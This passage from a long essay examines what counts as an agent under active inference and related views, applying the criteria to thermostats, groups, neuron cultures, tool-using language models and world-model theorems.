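The same team's maze and Tower of Hanoi tests show more clearly how far ahead a short-sighted agent can plan by working backward. The agent planned back up to 32 steps in the maze and, within milliseconds, up to 64 moves in the puzzle. In the maze, the mild preference for white squares amounted to odds of 2.7 to 1, and the strong preference to odds of 55 to 1. No culture was tested on either task in these studies, so the results apply only to the planning method.

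Friston and colleagues suggest that the cultures were "sentient" but not intentional, because they never played as fluently as the agent with intended states. The cultures' poor play is weak evidence for this. As the Cognitive Wonderland essay points out, a player in the real game only had to move the paddle up when the ball was above it and down when the ball was below. A culture that had partly learned this rule as a reflex would also play a little better than chance, without predicting anything.

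Researchers could adapt a test that psychologists use to tell planning from habit in animals. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the psychologists make the food unpleasant in a different setting and see whether the rat still presses the lever. With a culture, researchers could wait until it had learned to hit the ball. Then, outside the game, they could repeatedly deliver the burst that signals a hit, followed by random pulses. If the culture plans from predicted consequences, it should hit the ball less often when the game resumes, even before any new feedback. If it has only learned a reflex, its play should stay the same at first.

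### Whether any result could count against the principle

Kagan and colleagues describe the avoidance of unpredictable input as a testable implication of the free-energy principle, but if the cultures had failed to learn, that would not have ruled out the principle. Nobody had specified the cultures' models in advance, so a defender could have said that random pulses were not surprising under those models, just as darkness is not surprising to a cave fish.

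Isomura and colleagues are more careful. They accept that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, so they tested a forecast instead of only showing that their equations could fit the recordings. However, the forecast also assumed that the culture works like a single layer of neurons, that two groups of neurons represent the sources, and that activity and connections reduce the same cost function. If the forecast had failed, they could have changed any of these assumptions and kept the principle.

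A result supports a hypothesis when it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a successful forecast has a probability of 0.9 under a process theory and 0.3 under the alternatives taken together. Success then triples the odds in favour of the process theory. The same calculation can't be done for the principle by itself, because it gives the forecast no particular probability. This limitation follows from its defenders' view that no experiment could refute it.

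The principle can still be useful as a source of ideas. It led Kagan and colleagues to try unpredictable pulses as a training signal, and it gave Isomura and colleagues a specific balance between two kinds of plasticity. If it keeps leading neuroscientists to successful experiments they would not otherwise have thought of, they will have a good reason to use it, even if the neurons have no beliefs and the mathematics is only a good guide to how they change.

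## Which systems the criteria admit

A person is an agent on all four views, while a pendulum is one only if "agent" applies to almost everything. The views differ on many of the cases in between. The table applies each view's main requirement to eight systems, including a language model that uses tools such as a web browser.

| System | Does it persist by gathering evidence for itself? | Does it act by comparing consequences? | Can an observer attribute beliefs and goals to it? | Does it produce and maintain itself? |
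|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Yes, on the broadest reading | No | Yes, but physics predicts it just as well | No |
| Candle flame | Disputed, like its boundary | No | Yes, but physics predicts it just as well | It sustains itself but does not regulate itself |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes, very simple ones | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Insect | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
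| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group of people | If it has its own boundary | Depends on how it decides | Yes | Some groups might |
| Language model with tools | Depends on where one draws its boundary | Probably, on some tasks | Yes | No |

The bacterium and the language model show how the planning view differs from the enactive one. A bacterium constantly rebuilds itself, as the enactive view requires, but nobody knows whether it compares possible futures, as the planning view requires. A language model can work out what a command would do before running it, but its files would last for years on a disk without any effort on its part.

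In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston and colleagues define kinds of behaviour, so one system can show several. Someone who jerks a hand away from a hot pan is behaving reactively, and may then plan how to treat the burn. An insect might fly by reflex and still plan where to forage. The spoiled-food test that psychologists use on rats could provide evidence for or against such planning.

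### Testing the thermostat

A simple thermostat has a sensor, a controller and a heater. Suppose the sensor's reading is the sensory state, s, the controller's condition is the internal state, μ, and the heater's output is the active state, a. The room is external, η. The heater warms the room, the room warms the sensor, and the sensor changes the controller:

a → η → s → μ

The heater affects the controller only through the room, as Definition 4 of the path paper requires of a strange particle. A strange particle must also meet the paper's other definitions.

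| Condition | Does the thermostat meet it? |
|---|---|
| The interior encodes a belief about the outside | Only if the controller tracks the reading closely |
| There is at least one active state | Yes, the heater |
| Random fluctuations are negligible | Approximately |
| Active states do not directly influence internal states | Yes |

A thermostat controller that registers only "on" and "off" fails the first condition. On two evenings, the temperature reading might follow different paths between 19 and 21 degrees while the controller stays on throughout. Two sensory paths then correspond to one internal path, so the interior can't encode a separate belief for each. But a controller whose voltage follows the reading could meet the condition, and the thermostat would then be a strange particle.

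Friston and colleagues describe strange particles as inferring their own actions, but the thermostat does so only in a trivial sense. Its voltage determines the heater's state, so an observer can read the voltage as a belief about the heater that is always right. One can likewise infer from the position of a switch whether its lamp is lit.

*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* classes thermostats as merely reactive. This follows from the paper's definitions, because a thermostat does not predict the consequences of its actions. It turns the heater on because the room is cold now, and it has no state that represents how warm the room would become if the heater stayed off.

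A thermostat can therefore have the wiring of a strange particle without the kind of model that the narrower view of agency requires. The wiring is also a poor guide to whether a device allows for the effects of its own actions. Many older thermostats contain a small resistor, called an anticipator, that warms the temperature-sensitive strip whenever the heater is running. The strip heats up before the room does and turns the heater off early, so the room does not become too warm. If the strip counts as part of the interior, the heating circuit influences the interior directly and the thermostat is no longer a strange particle, although the resistor improves its control of the temperature. If the strip counts as the sensor, the thermostat is still a strange particle, even though the device works the same way under both descriptions.

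A thermostat could meet the narrower condition with better software. Suppose the room has to reach 20 degrees by 7 a.m. and the heater warms it by 2 degrees an hour. The heater must start at 4 a.m. if the room is at 14 degrees, but can wait until 6 a.m. if it is at 18. A thermostat that predicts the result of each starting time and picks the latest that works is comparing consequences, unlike one that always starts at 4 a.m. by habit. On the planning view, the predicting thermostat is an agent, although it has nothing at stake.

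Complicated machinery can also be reactive. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a robotics tutorial, describes a control scheme called AICON, in which many connected estimators each track part of the robot's situation. The robot takes whichever action would move it towards its goal most quickly at that moment, without predicting later observations. The tutorial presents AICON as an instance of active inference, with the goal as the prior preferences. But by the definitions that exclude the simple thermostat, the robot's behaviour is reactive.

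### When a group is an agent

If a boundary is enough for agency, agents can contain other agents. A group that interacts with the outside through only a few of its members might have its own Markov blanket, and so its own generative model. *As One and Many* (2024) reports simulations that compare such a group's model with its members' models.

The group repeatedly chose among three slot machines that produced the preferred outcome with probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. One member observed the outcome and passed it to between 4 and 100 internal members, who each used active inference to vote for a machine. Another member counted the votes and acted for the group. The researchers treated the group's observations and actions as if they came from one person, and estimated the group's action precision. As action precision increases, an agent goes from choosing nearly at random to choosing its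 best option almost every time.

| Members and voting rule | Precision of the group |
|---|---|
| Identical members; each machine's chance of selection equals its share of the votes | The same as that of each member |
| Members with different precision; same rule | Close to the members' average, but rising more slowly |
| Members with different precision; the machine with most votes always wins | Much higher, especially in large groups |
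| Members with different preferences; votes by share | Much lower |

Suppose each of 100 members votes for the best machine with probability 0.6 and for each of the two others with probability 0.2. If the group picks each machine with probability equal to its share of the vote, it also chooses the best one 60 per cent of the time. If the machine with the most votes always wins, the group chooses the best one almost every time, making it more reliable than any member. When members want different things, the group looks like one indecisive individual, even if every member has a clear preference. A group's apparent beliefs and preferences can therefore differ from those of everyone in it.

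*As One and Many* offers a useful way to describe groups, but it doesn't show that a group is an agent. The designers gave their group its boundary, and the paper does not address how a real group might acquire one. They also chose in advance which kind of model to fit. The members already knew the odds and never learned, so their choices did not depend on what they had just observed. A fixed habit of picking the best machine with a certain probability would have produced the same group behaviour.

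The member that acts for the group only counts votes and doesn't predict anything. That need not disqualify the group, since a person can plan even though no single neuron does. But to count the group as an agent on the planning view, we would need evidence that its choice changes when its members learn that a different choice would have better results. On the enactive view, we would need evidence that the group regenerates the processes that constitute it. A beehive is a much better candidate than people voting on a slot machine, because it raises its own replacement workers.

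### Language models before and after tools

Language models learn to predict text and use those predictions to produce it. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) called them atypical active inference agents, treating a model's output as its active states and the public text developers train it on as its sensory states. A model can influence its future training data when people publish what it writes, carry out its plans, connect it to other software or pick up ideas from it. But developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and the effects of a model's actions mostly did not feed back into that training. Speaking to Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit contrasted this with a person who moves a hand and immediately sees the result.

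In 2024, Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues called generative AI passive because it learns from data that others have collected, whereas living things learn their models by acting on the world, which grounds what they learn and gives them a sense that things matter. Kulveit and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of this argument, considered the difference one of degree and thought faster feedback might mostly remove it. They also expected feedback to make models more aware of themselves. Similarly, someone who could see the world only through dozens of security cameras might struggle to tell which person on the screens they were, but could find out by waving a hand.

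Both papers describe a period when most language models answered one prompt at a time. Models can now write programs, run them, read the error messages and try again throughout long tasks. A model's action changes a file or a web page, and the result comes back as input within seconds. This closes the loop between action and perception for as long as the task lasts.

In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues counted web search and learning within a conversation as only minimal versions of a closed loop, because what happens in use does not change the model's later training. That standard seems too strict for perception, since active inference separates fast inference about the present from slow learning. A person with severe amnesia who forms no lasting memories still sees a cup move after pushing it. Similarly, a model whose use does not affect its training can perceive what its actions do, although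 it can't carry lessons from one task to the next unless it keeps notes.

Kulveit and colleagues also predicted that closing the loop would by itself lead models to change the world to fit their predictions. Today's tool-using models are poor evidence for this, because developers also train them with rewards for completing tasks, and those rewards alone could explain their agent-like behaviour. In his conversation with Filan, Kulveit said that a predictive system without built-in preferences would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable.

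A language model may meet the wiring condition because its own words return to it as part of its input. If that input counts as sensory, the model's actions influence its interior only through its senses. But a strange particle can't have significant randomness in its actions, and most language models pick each word partly at random. The same model would therefore fail the definition in normal use but could pass if someone set it to always choose the most probable word, which is an odd thing for agency to depend on.

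A better question is whether a model compares consequences, which researchers can test much as they would in an animal. Suppose a model reads in a manual that a familiar command now deletes files, and then avoids the command without first seeing it delete anything. A fixed habit would not produce that change, and models routinely adapt to instructions of this kind. They also write out possible steps and likely results before acting, although what they write may not determine what they choose.

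Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, are more sceptical. They call systems built on language models "agentic", meaning they give an impression of agency, and reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present probably means only organisms. They cite critics who say that language models have no goals independent of their prompts. This is a good reason to deny that a model has needs of its own but a weak one to deny that it plans, since an employee given an assignment still has to work out how to complete it.

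Accounts also disagree about whether an agent needs a body. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* distinguishes physical agents, whose actions change what they sense next, from "offline" AI systems without embodied interaction. A model that edits files also changes its own later inputs, but it has no body that moves. Kulveit and colleagues adopt Simon McGregor's distinction between having a tangible body and being situated, which means interacting physically with some part of the universe. Language models are situated in this sense, and the mathematics of active inference requires nothing more.

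### What a capable agent must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that reliably completes long tasks must contain a model of its environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state, and that every state is reachable from every other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent follows a fixed rule that maps its history and goal to an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between two such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

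The proof shows how to recover P by asking the agent to choose between goals. For example, an animal is allowed ten searches of a bush, and each finds food with a probability of 0.7 that the observer doesn't know. The observer offers it two goals, to find food at most r times or to find it more than r times, and raises r step by step. With r at 6, "at most" has a probability of 0.35, so a perfect agent aims for more than 6. With r at 7, "at most" has a probability of 0.62, and the agent switches. The switch tells the observer that the probability of food is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more searches would narrow the range. An agent that sometimes chooses the worse goal makes the switching point less exact. In general, the error in the recovered probability is at most

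√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

An observer can recover an accurate model even from an agent that often fails, as long as the agent can pursue long enough sequences of sub-goals. The method also worked on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered models was low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

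The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can make choices that reveal nothing about the probabilities. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. This fits the claim that a reactive system can do without a model. But the simulated agents that *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* calls "sentient" sometimes looked only one move ahead, and in those cases the theorem can't show from their behaviour alone that they have a model.

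The theorem gives the planning view limited support. It shows that some highly capable agents must contain information about the consequences of their actions, but Richens and colleagues point out that it does not show they use this information to plan. In principle, a table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. An observer could extract a world model from the table, yet choosing an action would only require looking it up. Having a world model also does not make something an agent, since a weather simulation can predict storms without pursuing any goal.

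*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the result more local. It first proves that no imperfect agent of a certain kind can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on goals of every length, because small errors accumulate. If an agent has 99 per cent of the best possible chance at each of 500 independent steps, its chance of completing all of them is less than 1 per cent of the best possible. The theorem by Richens and colleagues avoids this problem by limiting the length of the goals, but Lu and colleagues think that even then a few difficult transitions could largely determine the guarantee.

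They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on these goals, the error is at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the two limits are as follows.

| Sub-goals, n | Failure allowance, δ | Richens and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
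| 51 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.141 | No guarantee |

The newer limit is much tighter for agents that rarely fail at goals of moderate length. The older limit can be tighter for very long goals, because part of the newer one does not shrink as n grows.

In a simulated maze with 625 positions, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed it. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. A capable agent may therefore accurately model only the parts of its world that it handles well.

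The test requires a reliable outside estimate of the true probability, such as one from a simulator. Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent performs badly at a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell whether the agent is planning badly with a good model or planning well with a wrong one.

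Tool-using language models complete many kinds of long task, so these theorems suggest that the models contain information about what their actions do. The theorems don't prove this, because a model working on a computer sees only part of that computer's state, and other people and programs keep changing it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an agent must know about things it can't observe, and much of active inference concerns those hidden causes.

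### Agency by degrees

The 2025 consciousness paper *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* still describes the free-energy principle as explaining why "any thing that physically exists" looks as if it infers its surroundings. Gardner and Baulin point out that broad formal definitions of an agent can include thermostats and even soap bubbles. Wolfgang Stegemann, a reader commenting on an interview with Friston in Brains' *AI and Agency*, wrote that a framework that "accommodates all possible outcomes explains none". Kulveit, who is sympathetic to the theory, told Filan that it may be too ambitious in trying to cover everything. He compared its present state to that of quantum physics in the 1920s, when researchers were unsure which formulations were equivalent. He did not take the confusion as strong evidence that the theory is wrong.

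A concept can apply to everything and still be useful. Every ordinary object has mass, for example, and the concept is useful because physicists can measure how much mass an object has and predict what difference it makes. A theory on which everything is an agent needs a comparable measure of agency.

Gradualists think experiments can supply a scale of agency. The biologist Michael Levin argues that philosophers cannot settle by reasoning alone how much agency a system has. He thinks researchers should test which way of treating the system lets them predict and control it most efficiently. Changing what a clock does requires altering its parts. A thermostat needs only a new set point, a dog responds to training, and a person may respond to an argument. *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (Friston et al., 2020) suggests another scale, based on how far into the future a creature's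 apparent beliefs reach.

Both proposals replace a yes-or-no verdict with a scale that researchers can investigate, but the two scales can rank systems differently. A chess program looks many moves ahead but does nothing to keep itself in existence, while a bacterium keeps itself alive but may not look ahead at all. Experiments can't settle which should rank higher, because that depends on a decision about what matters in agency. Levin's standard also depends on what the observer already knows, since an engineer with a wiring diagram doesn't need to think of a thermostat as wanting anything.

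One way to reduce this dependence would be to compare the length of a system's description with and without goals. A thermostat's rule, "on below 19 degrees, off above 21", is about as short as "it wants the room to be near 20", so attributing a goal to the thermostat barely shortens the description. A traveller who wants to catch the 8.15 train may walk, call a taxi or borrow a bicycle, depending on what is available. Without the goal, a description of the traveller's movements would need a new entry for every obstacle, while the goal stays the same.
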